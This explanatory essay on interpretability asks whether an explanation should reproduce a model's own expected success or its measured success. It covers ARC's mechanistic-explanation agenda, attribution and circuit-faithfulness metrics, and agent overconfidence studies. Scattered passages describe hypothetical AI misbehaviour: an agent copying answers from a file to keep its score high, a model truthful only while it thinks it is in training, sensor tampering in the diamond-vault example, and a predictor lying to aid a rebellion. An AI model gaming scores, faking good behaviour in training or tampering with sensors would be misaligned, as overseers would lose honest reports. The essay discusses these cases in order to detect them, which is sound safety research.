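# Should an explanation of an AI model reproduce what the model believes or what actually happens?

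## Two questions about why a model succeeds

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model. Researchers use a neural network's weights, the many numbers adjusted during training, to try to work out why it behaves as it does. When the network works alone, everything that produces an answer lies in the weights and the input. But many models now run code, search the web, and write to people, so part of the reason they succeed lies outside them. An explanation of their success could therefore cover either why the model expects to succeed or why it actually does.

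Suppose an agent solves arithmetic problems with a calculator and is nearly always right. It reads a problem, turns it into an expression, sends the expression to the calculator and gives what the calculator returns as its answer.

Why does the model expect to be right? If it expects anything, the reason is in its weights. During training, answers taken from the calculator scored well, and the weights now hold something that works like trust in the calculator, along with the machinery that turns a problem into an expression. Why is the model right? The machinery for writing expressions is part of this explanation too, but the trust does not make the answers correct. They are correct because the calculator multiplies and divides properly and the connection returns the result unaltered.

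If someone replaced the agent's calculator with one that drops the last digit, the agent's weights would not change. It would start out as confident as before but get its sums wrong, and an analyst who had only the weights could not tell which calculator it was using. Similarly, an agent trained with a faulty calculator might keep expecting errors after being given a perfect one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI, has faced this problem most directly. Christiano describes its work as white-box analysis of neural networks, which uses a network's internals as well as its answers. Its mission, according to METR's profile page *Paul Christiano*, is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. (METR, which evaluates AI models, began inside ARC as ARC Evals and is now separate.)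 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and set out its plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations for how powerful networks behave in training, use them to predict how the same networks will behave elsewhere, and build those predictions into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

### What a mechanistic explanation is

A mechanistic explanation derives a model's behaviour from its weights and inputs, without extrapolating from observed behaviour.

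The second half of that definition is unusual, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not claim to have fully defined "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer offers a rule instead of a strict definition: never assume that the behaviour you haven't seen looks like the behaviour you have. Under this rule, if a model made few errors on a hundred random inputs, you can't conclude from this that it makes few errors on average. The rule also applies to the model's parts. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred examples, you can't treat them as correlated on that basis alone.

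Winer gives an example using the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, a little over a billion of them. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average score. An ordinary sampler might draw 1,000 numbers at random, find 530 scores of +1 and 470 of −1, and report an average of 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimator starts from the argument that the scores should balance out and that one number's score should be no guide to another's. Its initial estimate is therefore zero, and the same 1,000 numbers correct it only for their own scores, adding 60 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. Both methods use the same random sample, but only the ordinary sampler treats it as representative of the remaining numbers.

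The mechanistic answer is only as good as the argument behind it, and Winer concedes that this kind of estimator could perform terribly. ARC is betting that whenever such an argument fails, there is a better one that would show why the first failed and that the estimator could use as advice.

Scientists often have this sort of understanding of other systems. Christiano's examples in *Returning to ARC* include billiard balls that collect on one side of a simulated table and a search method that works 99% of the time when theory suggested 1%. In nearly every case, he argues, people have eventually understood the system well enough for calculation and experiment to agree. Language models are the exception. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can calculate that rate from how the model works.

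The calculator agent's own account of why its answer is correct would be easier to get, but it needs explaining as much as the arithmetic does. The same weights produce both, and training may have shaped the account to satisfy whoever reads it, though it may still be true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's internal activations, layer by layer, over a given set of inputs. A plausible explanation can fail this test even if it matches the model's final output. For example, if the agent used the calculator but reports that it did long division, its report is false even though it gives the right number. But the test only compares an explanation with what happens inside the model, so an account of the calculator agent could match every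 activation and still leave open whether the calculator works.

ARC wants a mechanistic explanation to be a mathematical object that a computer can use to calculate things about the model, not a summary for human readers. Its researchers have said that for a network with a trillion parameters, they hope for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which would be too long for anyone to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, think people must be able to understand the algorithms that networks learn, and that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if they cannot.

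### Why people want one

Much of the appeal is the hope of predicting failures too rare to turn up in tests. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple scheme for making a model safe. A detector labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for inputs that make the model set off the detector, while another trains the model not to set it off. Checking whether this has worked requires knowing how often the model still produces catastrophic outputs, and if the only way to measure that is to run the model and count, small rates can go undetected. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a hundred thousand independent test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. ARC's stated goal since 2025 has been to outperform random sampling at understanding what networks do. Winer describes the hope as inferring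 how often a model will do something unacceptable from facts about the algorithm it has learned, without needing an example of it doing so.

More testing would not help with a failure that depends on whether the model believes it is being tested. Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its record in training could be perfect, but someone who understood why it was accurate there would have reason to predict that its accuracy would fall once it thought training was over.

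People also want to notice good results achieved by bad means. The arithmetic agent might find the file that holds the answers and stop using its calculator, and its score would stay high or improve. An explanation of how it normally gets its answers might show that these came from somewhere else. ARC calls this kind of check mechanistic anomaly detection, though Winer admits that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

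Not everyone in the field thinks such ambitious work is the best use of effort. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems it could attack directly. Christiano himself gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals include explaining models that learned from real-world data, which *Returning to ARC* notes requires separating learning about the environment from testing the model's computational machinery. The separation looks easy for the calculator agent, because the calculator is distinct from the network, but it is harder when the tool is the internet.

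### Matolcsi's puzzle

David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he had come to doubt that its plan could work. He then wrote three posts on the obstacles he saw. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) recommends them to readers who want the details of ARC's plans and the objections to them. One of the obstacles concerns behaviour that depends on things outside the model.

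Matolcsi argued that if a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its high success rate has to cover why the Python interpreter works. If the model uses Google, the explanation has to cover what is on the internet, and if it talks to people, the explanation has to include something about human nature. Nobody can get all of that from the model's weights, so ARC concluded that the best one could hope for was an explanation that would "know as much as the model knows" about the internet, people and everything else outside it. This report calls that requirement the knowledge standard. ARC expected an explanation that met it to be rich enough for its safety purposes. Such an explanation should still expose a model that tampers with the sensors people use to check its work, or one that behaves well in training only to get through it.

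Matolcsi then asked what the explanation is explaining. It was supposed to reproduce the model's high accuracy, which depends partly on what the interpreter and the internet are really like. If the explanation may refer only to what the model believes about them, it seems to explain why the model believes it will be accurate. In the calculator case, such an explanation can show that the agent treats the calculator as reliable. To explain why the answers are correct, it also needs the premise that the calculator is reliable, which doesn't follow from how the agent treats it.

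As Matolcsi understood the discussions, ARC agreed that it should explain the model's real behaviour, not the model's beliefs about its own performance. He wrote that he never understood how this fitted with requiring the explanation to contain only as much knowledge as the model has. He also warned that his posts probably misrepresented some of his colleagues' views, so the puzzle may come partly from his incomplete view of a plan that few people had written down. But the same puzzle arises in the case of the calculator agent, which does not depend on ARC's internal debates.

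In a footnote, Matolcsi also doubted that an AI necessarily has beliefs about the reasons for its actions, and found it unclear what having them would mean. The calculator agent may send off its expressions only because training reinforced doing so, without any thought that the answer will be right because the calculator is accurate. Explaining the model's expectations instead of its actual success might therefore fail, because the model might have no such expectations.

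An explanation of a model's success might be about any of three things. Predicted success is the chance of success that the model itself assigns, where it makes sense to say that it assigns one. Measured success is how often the model is scored as successful on the task. The intended outcome is what the people who set the task wanted, which a score or a sensor may fail to show. For example, an agent that copies from the answer file could predict full marks and receive them without showing whether it can solve the problems, which is what the people who set them wanted to know.

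In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi that an explanation still has to account for the model's measured accuracy, and that it has to include facts such as the calculator's reliability.

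## Choosing which success the explanation must reproduce

The calculator agent has more than one success rate, and an explanation has to reproduce a particular one. Whoever asks for the explanation therefore has to choose this target before anyone starts analyzing the weights.

Suppose the agent writes the right expression for 95% of its problems. Of those problems, 80% are multiplications, which the calculator never gets wrong, and 20% are divisions, which it gets right only half the time. To keep the sums simple, assume that the agent handles both kinds equally well and never reaches a right answer by luck. If it trusts the calculator completely, it will predict 95% success, since a badly written expression is the only thing it expects to go wrong. On divisions its real rate is half of that, 47.5%, so its measured success overall is

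0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.475 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

The 9.5-point gap between the two figures consists entirely of divisions for which the agent wrote the right expression but the calculator returned the wrong result. An explanation that must reproduce the 95% figure needs to cover only the agent's skill with expressions and its trust in the calculator. Reproducing the 85.5% figure also requires knowing how often the calculator fails on divisions and how many of the problems are divisions, and neither fact is in this agent's weights.

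An explanation can reproduce a single average and still be wrong, though. Someone who believed the agent writes the right expression 90% of the time and the calculator is right 95% of the time on every kind of problem would also get 85.5% (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855). Both beliefs are false, but the errors cancel. If half the problems became divisions, the agent's real success rate would fall to 71.25%, while the false account would still give 85.5%. Asking for the success rate on each kind of problem would have exposed the mistake at once.

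The agent may or may not expect success, and either way it may succeed or fail, which gives four cases. In the table below, the agent "expects success" if it puts its chance of success above one half.

| The agent expects | What happens | Example | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | It trusts the calculator and gets only multiplications | 95% | 95% |
| Success | Failure | It trusts the calculator and gets only divisions | 95% | 47.5% |
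| Failure | Success | It learned in training to expect bad divisions, someone has since repaired the calculator, and it gets only divisions | 47.5% | 95% |
| Failure | Failure | It learned in training to expect bad divisions, nobody has repaired the calculator, and it gets only divisions | 47.5% | 47.5% |

When every problem is a multiplication, the agent's confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so an explanation of its confidence can be mistaken for an explanation of its accuracy. The analyst can tell which one they have explained only by testing a case where the two numbers differ. We would need experiments to learn how closely real models' expectations match their results.

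### Credit for a prediction and credit for its accuracy

Changing the target can also reverse the credit that a part of the explanation receives, as attribution methods show. These methods divide some quantity among a model's inputs, often by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings. Players join the team one at a time, and each player's share is the average change in the total when that player joins, taken over every possible order. The rule works for any total, so the analyst has to choose which total to share out.

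Suppose a model predicts f = x₁ + x₂ when the truth is y = x₁, and the two inputs are independent standard normal variables. The model captures the correct signal, x₁, but adds x₂, which is pure noise for predicting y.

If the total is the variance of the prediction, the inputs look equally important. The variance is 2, and each input contributes 1 regardless of which joins first.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, instead divide up the reduction in the model's loss, which here is its squared error. Their method, SAGE, starts from the loss when the model has no inputs and can only give its average prediction. It then measures how far the loss falls as inputs become available. When an input is missing, SAGE uses the model's average prediction given the inputs that remain. For the example, this gives four cases.

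| Inputs available | Prediction | Mean squared error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | x₂ | 2 | −1 |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 |

Adding x₁ increases the reduction in error by 1 whether it joins first (from 0 to 1) or after x₂ (from −1 to 0), so its Shapley value is +1. Adding x₂ decreases the reduction by 1 whether it joins first (from 0 to −1) or after x₁ (from 1 to 0), so its value is −1. The two values add up to zero, as they should, because the full model's mean squared error is 1, the same as guessing zero every time.

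So x₂ accounts for half of what the model predicts, but it also cancels all the benefit of x₁. The even split, or its counterpart for a single case, explains why the model output 1.7 on a given occasion, while the −1 for x₂ explains why the model is useless.

Covert and colleagues also tried SAGE on a case much like the faulty calculator. They kept a trained model unchanged and corrupted its test data, which came from a Portuguese bank's marketing records. In one copy of the data they moved the month forward by one, in another they gave the length of phone calls in seconds instead of minutes, and in a third they gave it in hours. The model was less accurate on all three copies. The score for the month fell far below its value on clean data, and the change in units was also detectable from the scores for call length.

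A negative score is not always a reason to delete an input. Deleting x₂ would make the toy model perfect, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, warns against using such scores as a general guide to which inputs to keep. It cites counterexamples in which the rules behind the Shapley value do not lead to a good selection.

To get from credit for predictions to credit for success, an analyst has to bring in the right answers. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, show how this works for models that sort things into classes. They take the probability that the model gives to the true class of each example, divide it among the inputs, and average the shares over the data. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of default to a borrower who in fact repays. An explanation of the prediction of default would divide up the 90%, while theirs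 divides up the 10% that the model gave to repayment, in each case after subtracting a baseline. Their averaged shares add up to the model's accuracy, less the accuracy it would have if it labelled each example by looking at a different, randomly chosen one. (Accuracy here means how often the model would be right if it drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, which is not the same as always giving its top choice.)

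Everything in that calculation can come from the model and its inputs except the right answers, which have to come from outside, as the calculator's fault rate does.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known dispute about attribution that sounds like the choice between predicted and measured success. To find out what a model would do without knowing someone's income, an analyst has to replace the income with other values, and there are two popular ways to choose them. The "observational" method fills in incomes typical of people with the same known features. The "interventional" method breaks the link between the known features and the missing ones, for instance by drawing incomes from the population at large.

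Each method has an awkward consequence. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from health survey data on 25,535 people, without using body mass index as an input. The observational method still assigned body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with inputs that the model did use. The interventional method assigned it none. But the interventional method breaks the links between features, so it runs the model on people who could not exist. Frye and colleagues give the example of census records that combine "never married" with "husband".

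Chen and colleagues argue that the right method depends on the purpose. For people whom a bank has refused a loan, they recommend the interventional method, which is true to the model. They trained a model on data from a lending site and reset each hypothetical applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default far more than following the observational one. For biologists looking for the genes behind a response to a drug, they recommend the observational method, which is true to the data. They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. When they explained a model that used only a few of the genes, the observational ranking recovered more of the true 40, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model did not use.

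Both methods divide up the model's output rather than explain its accuracy, and they differ only in what they substitute for the absent features. In the example with f = x₁ + x₂, the inputs are independent, so the two methods give the same result. If both inputs equal 1, the model predicts 2 but the truth is 1. Both methods give each input a credit of 1, which doesn't show that x₂ caused the error.

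The experiments fit this reading. In the loan study, an explanation did well if it lowered the model's predicted odds of default, whether or not the borrower would actually have repaid. The gene study used the truth only to judge the finished ranking. The ranking itself still divided the model's output among the genes, and it identified genes that really matter only because the model had learned something real about them.

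Choosing to explain accuracy leaves open how to fill in missing inputs, so the two choices are separate. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the observational method, but in practice they draw the missing inputs independently because that is easier to compute. They acknowledge that this moves the scores towards the model's mechanism and away from the information in each input. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that uses only the data and the model's predictions. Because it cannot run the model on new inputs, it has to be true to the data, but it still estimates credit for predictions rather than accuracy.

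### Matching outputs and recovering loss

Attribution methods treat a model as a box with inputs, but researchers who look inside face the same choice of target when they test circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out some task. To test one, researchers run the network but replace the signals from everything outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, averages or zeros. They can then compare either the circuit's outputs or its performance on the task with the full model's.

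Comparing outputs usually means measuring the KL divergence, which is zero only when the circuit gives every possible answer the same probability as the model does, mistakes included. Comparing performance means asking how much of the model's success survives. *Causal scrubbing*, which presents a method from the research group Redwood Research, uses a score of this kind, the percentage of loss recovered. The method takes a hypothesis about which information matters at each point in the network. It then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap makes no difference. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay where it was. The score is

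(random loss − loss after the swaps) ÷ (random loss − model's loss),

where the random loss is what remains after shuffling the correct answers so that they no longer line up with the model's outputs. A perfect match gives 100%, and the score can go above that or below zero.

The method was designed to use average loss because some of what a model does is noise, and an explanation that reproduced the model's full range of outputs would have to explain the noise too. The example given is an untrained network with random weights. It does nothing interesting, but an explanation that had to match its outputs would have to account for all of them. This is a good reason to prefer average loss, at least for someone who only wants to know why a model does well.

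The price is that errors can cancel, as they did for the false account of the calculator agent. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which the truth is known. A program has to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1. It adds them correctly and then mistakenly adds 2, so it is always off by 2. A false hypothesis holds that the last number makes no difference. To test this, causal scrubbing swaps the last number for one from another list:

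- Half the time the new number is the same as the old one, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, which cancels the mistake, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time +1 replaces −1, which adds to the mistake, and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2. Shuffled answers give an average error of 6, so the hypothesis scores (6 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 100%, even though it is wrong about what the program computes. Comparing outputs would have revealed the mistake, because the swap changes the program's output by 2 half the time. Checking the loss on each list separately, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends, would also have revealed it. The risk of a misleading score is greatest when a model performs badly, because a wrong hypothesis can then improve some answers while making others worse.

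If a model is perfect, its loss is zero on every input. *Causal scrubbing* notes in its appendix that a function that always returns zero is then an acceptable replacement for the whole calculation. This explanation would match the target exactly but contain no information about the model.

The word "faithfulness" long covered both kinds of comparison. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that researchers used it for two different goals, and sometimes looked for circuits with one goal in mind and scored them by the other. Their benchmark gives each goal its own score. Both start from the model's preference for the right answer over a competing one. Let f be the share of that preference that a circuit retains, so that f = 0 for a network with every component knocked out and f = 1 for the full model. The two scores are then

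CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk,

where k is the proportion of the network's connections in the circuit. In practice Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from a thousandth of the connections to all of them.

A circuit with f = 1.2 favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. This raises CPR, where higher is better, but it also raises CMD, where the best score is 0, because the circuit is 0.2 away from the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model do well and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. The choice of metric affects which methods rank highest. One method that trains its circuits to preserve the model's behaviour was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR.

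Circuits sometimes outperform the models they are meant to explain. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to retrain a model so that fewer components carry a given behaviour. On one of its four tasks, the resulting circuits had a median accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 76.4% for the original model. Circuits can do this by removing pathways that distract from the right answer. That is an improvement for someone building a better model, but an explanation without those pathways leaves out part of the reason for the original model's mistakes.

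CMD can also penalize a method for correctly finding a harmful component. Some methods rank components by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful, so a component that pushes strongly against the right answer enters the circuit early. This lowers f and worsens CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to the score for this reason and moves its CMD results to an appendix. The objection seems fair for small circuits, which may contain a harmful component without the helpful ones that outweigh it in the full model.

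Another problem is that, although CMD measures distance from the model, f is still an average over many prompts, so a circuit can match the model's average without matching its individual answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes the general point that averaged faithfulness can hide failures on single inputs, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large those failures can be.

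They split each test set into prompts the model answered correctly and prompts it got wrong, then checked how often the circuit gave the model's answer in each group. Their main case is a much-studied task in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The best-known circuit for this task, worked out by hand, scored 0.956 for faithfulness when averages replaced the signals from outside the circuit. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The test allowed only two answers, so the circuit gave the correct name on the other 84.8% of the model's errors. The model made 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, so the circuit agreed with it almost 99% of the time overall.

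Part of the gap arises because a model's errors tend to be close calls, so a small disturbance can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several gaps on science questions shrank, but a gap remained in every setting they reported for the naming task. The gap also remained when they searched for circuits by matching the model's outputs. Those circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors on the naming task when averages replaced the signals from outside the circuit.

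The errors had causes inside the model. Zhang and colleagues restored attention heads that the hand-made circuit had left out, each at particular positions in the sentence. On a fresh set of prompts, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Some of these errors depended on the object being given. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, giving the added heads the word "snack" in place of the original object restored the right name. An explanation of what GPT-2 small does must include this dependence, even if an explanation of why it succeeds can leave it out. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on right and wrong answers separately, and they regard reproducing a model's errors as necessary but not sufficient for explaining it.

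Output matching can mislead as well. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. One reason is that the replaced signals change the conditions in which the circuit operates, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements. Geng and colleagues picked out 100 of these misrankings and reversed 96 by restoring selected original signals. Some disagreement between the two measures is unavoidable, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close answer while a larger change elsewhere flips nothing. But the choice of replacement strongly affected how often they disagreed. Among circuits that the team made by editing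 a known circuit for comparing years, the one with the better score reproduced the model's behaviour less well in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

Matching a model's output on every input is a more demanding target than matching its score. Someone who can reproduce every answer can work out the score from the answer key, but the score alone isn't enough to recover the answers. This is true when the task is to name the person who receives the apple, because the scorer checks only the model's output. The calculator agent is an exception because its score also depends on the calculator.

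### Matching the target to the purpose

An explanation used to audit a single decision should reproduce the model's output in that case, right or wrong. If a bank's model refuses an applicant, the applicant wants to know what the model did with the application, which is a separate question from whether they would have repaid. An explanation that recovers the model's average loss could still be wrong about this applicant. Predicted success becomes relevant when the audit is about fault. If the calculator agent returns a wrong quotient, it matters whether the agent had no reason to doubt the calculator or expected a bad result and passed it on anyway.

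Forecasting requires a measured success rate for each kind of case that might become more or less common. The agent's own prediction would be 95% for any mix of multiplications and divisions, so it doesn't help someone who expects more divisions next month. The forecaster also needs to know the mix, so the Alignment Research Center plans to combine its estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive.

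An analyst can sometimes explain a model together with whatever scores it. Neyman and colleagues treat a network and its catastrophe detector as a single function, and ask for that function's average output over random inputs. Causal scrubbing also doesn't separate the model from the measure of its performance. An analyst could include the calculator in the same way, since it is also a program, and the target would then be 85.5% from the start. An analyst could not include the internet or a group of people as neatly.

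Catching deception is harder, because predicted and measured success may agree, as they do for the agent that copies from the answer file. An explanation that only reproduces the 100% score will not reveal the gap between that score and the intended outcome. To reveal it, the explanation has to derive the score from the steps the agent actually took, including its use of the answer file. Even then, a high score for bad work could be an honest mistake by an agent that misunderstood the task. The analyst can help settle this by examining separately what score the agent expects and whether it believes it achieved the intended outcome. An agent that expects full marks is mistaken if it believes it did what people wanted, but deceptive if it knows they would reject its work.

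## Explaining only what the model believes

A model's prediction of its own success is the easiest target to derive from its internals, because the weights and the input determine it. An analyst doesn't need to know whether the calculator works or what is on the internet.

Explaining only what the model believes gives the analyst a well-defined job. Anyone with the weights can run the model to check the derivation, and later events cannot overturn the result. This job may also matter most to people who worry about deception.

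### The diamond in the vault

In 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed explaining a model's predictions in this way. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check for themselves.) In its example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model is excellent at predicting what they will show over the next hour. People could use the model to choose a plan for guarding the diamond, one after which it predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. But the cameras could show the same images because the diamond stayed in place or because someone tampered with them.

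The model predicts images with a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to add up to a diamond, every camera has to show the same diamond from its own angle, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. ARC wanted to explain this prediction without mentioning training, so the explanation couldn't be that training rewarded the model for matching reality and that real diamonds tend to stay where they are. By the time training ends, whatever it taught the model is in the weights, so the weights and the inputs should be enough to explain the prediction. Two models could predict identical images and still need different explanations. One might treat objects as basic units that stay put unless something moves them, while the other might simulate light bouncing off atoms.

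Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the model foresees the swap. It still predicts video of an undisturbed diamond. In the usual derivation for the model that simulates light, the images stay the same because the light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. After the swap, the light reflects off different atoms, so a correct derivation has to include the thief, who noted how the diamond looked and made a fake to match. If the thief fed false images to the cameras instead, the derivation would have to include that. ARC hoped to catch such cases by checking whether the usual reason still held for a new input.

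An explanation of the prediction can therefore reveal tampering before it happens, even if the tampering would fail. Suppose the model expects a doctored video feed to fool the guards, but the trick wouldn't work. An explanation of the real footage would have to cover why the trick failed, while an explanation of the prediction would show that the model predicted a trick and still predicted a safe-looking diamond, which is what someone choosing a plan needs to know.

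ARC also imagines a video predictor that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. In training, it predicts accurately because it concludes it must do so to survive. Once in use, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. In both cases, its answers depend on what it expects them to cause, so an explanation that left out its expectations would miss what connects the two behaviors.

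Besides the weights, the proposal requires only a description of the inputs, because the explanation has to cover a whole range of cases. It doesn't require information about what happens in the vault.

### What the explanation misses

Suppose the thief has a tool that the model has never encountered. The model predicts for the usual reasons that the diamond will stay on camera, and an hour later the diamond is gone. A perfect explanation of the prediction would not have helped anyone foresee the theft, because it has to reproduce the model's mistake. The calculator agent's 95% prediction of success has the same problem, since an analyst who corrects it to 85.5% is no longer explaining what the agent believes.

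A model can also do better than it expects. For example, an agent may still distrust its calculator after someone has repaired it. A correct account of its pessimism doesn't explain its success, because the success comes from a repair the agent doesn't know about.

Other models may succeed without representing their chance of success. ARC has studied small networks that find the second-largest number in a list. The weights and the input lists determine how often such a network is right, but the network need not represent that frequency internally. If it assigns a probability to each position in the list, an analyst could interpret the highest one as the network's prediction of its own success, but this would only be the analyst's interpretation, since no later step in the network uses the number. The calculator agent might be similar if it has learned to send off expressions without predicting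 whether this will work.

It may be unclear what a model believes, even if it makes sophisticated predictions. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, the method takes a smaller number a, raises it to the power n, and checks whether dividing the result by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for most choices of a. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of a, because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. A program that runs only this test gives the same result for 561 as for a prime, and no step of its calculation distinguishes the two cases.

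A predictor might predict smiling faces both when people are happy and when someone has tampered with the sensors, without computing anything that distinguishes the two cases. In a sense it wouldn't know which it was predicting, so explaining its beliefs would not expose the tampering. ARC refused to dismiss such a case on the grounds that the AI didn't know, because "knowledge" is so vague and the AI could still disempower people. ARC had no confirmed example of indistinguishable mechanisms. Numbers like 561 pass Fermat's primality test as primes do, but better tests tell them apart. Still, ARC gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

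### What models say about their chances

How much the false beliefs matter depends on how far predicted success is from measured success, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the model. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives a precise definition of a good answer. At each step t, the agent's stated confidence should match

P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where Y is 1 if the task ends in success and hₜ is everything the agent has seen so far. It follows that a good forecaster's average over many tasks should equal its overall success rate at every stage. New evidence will raise some forecasts and lower others, but these changes should cancel out.

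Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected forecasts at several stages of 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks usually require changes to several files. The forecaster was always a separate agent built on the same model as the agent doing the work. Before the work began, the forecaster could read the code but not run it. Later it saw part of the other agent's work, and at the end it reviewed the finished change. The table gives average forecasts in percent, some calculated by adding the reported overestimate to the actual rate.

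| When the forecast was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway through | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the work | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

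Claude's 17% is the only one of the 18 forecasts that is too low. Its confidence had fallen since the first quarter of the work, but the fall averaged 46 points on tasks that succeeded and 38 points on tasks that failed, so it wasn't a sign that Claude could predict which tasks would fail.

The forecasts were also poor for individual tasks. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. GPT's forecasts before the work scored 0.33. Forecasting its actual success rate, 35%, for every task would have scored about 0.23 (0.35 × 0.65). The same comparison is 0.34 against 0.20 for Claude and 0.77 against 0.17 for Gemini. The forecasts did contain a little information about which tasks would succeed. The AUROC measures how often a successful task gets a higher forecast than a failed one,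 and guessing would give 50%. It was 62% for GPT, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had found the same pattern in Llama, GPT and Claude models. They asked the models to forecast their success before each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. Ten models then worked through 499 longer software tasks and gave a forecast after every use of a tool. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, unlike Claude Opus 4.5 in Kaddour and colleagues' later experiment. The two experiments differed in the question asked as well as the models tested. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to judge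 the first.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on terminal tasks, where an agent works by typing commands into a computer. Each model saw only the task description before giving its forecast. The stated rates here are the reported overestimate plus the actual success rate on a single attempt.

| Model | Stated, TBLite (100 tasks) | Actual | Stated, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Actual |
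|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 72.8% | about 77% | 62.3% |
| Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55.1% | about 56% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42.0% | about 63% | 21.6% |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40.

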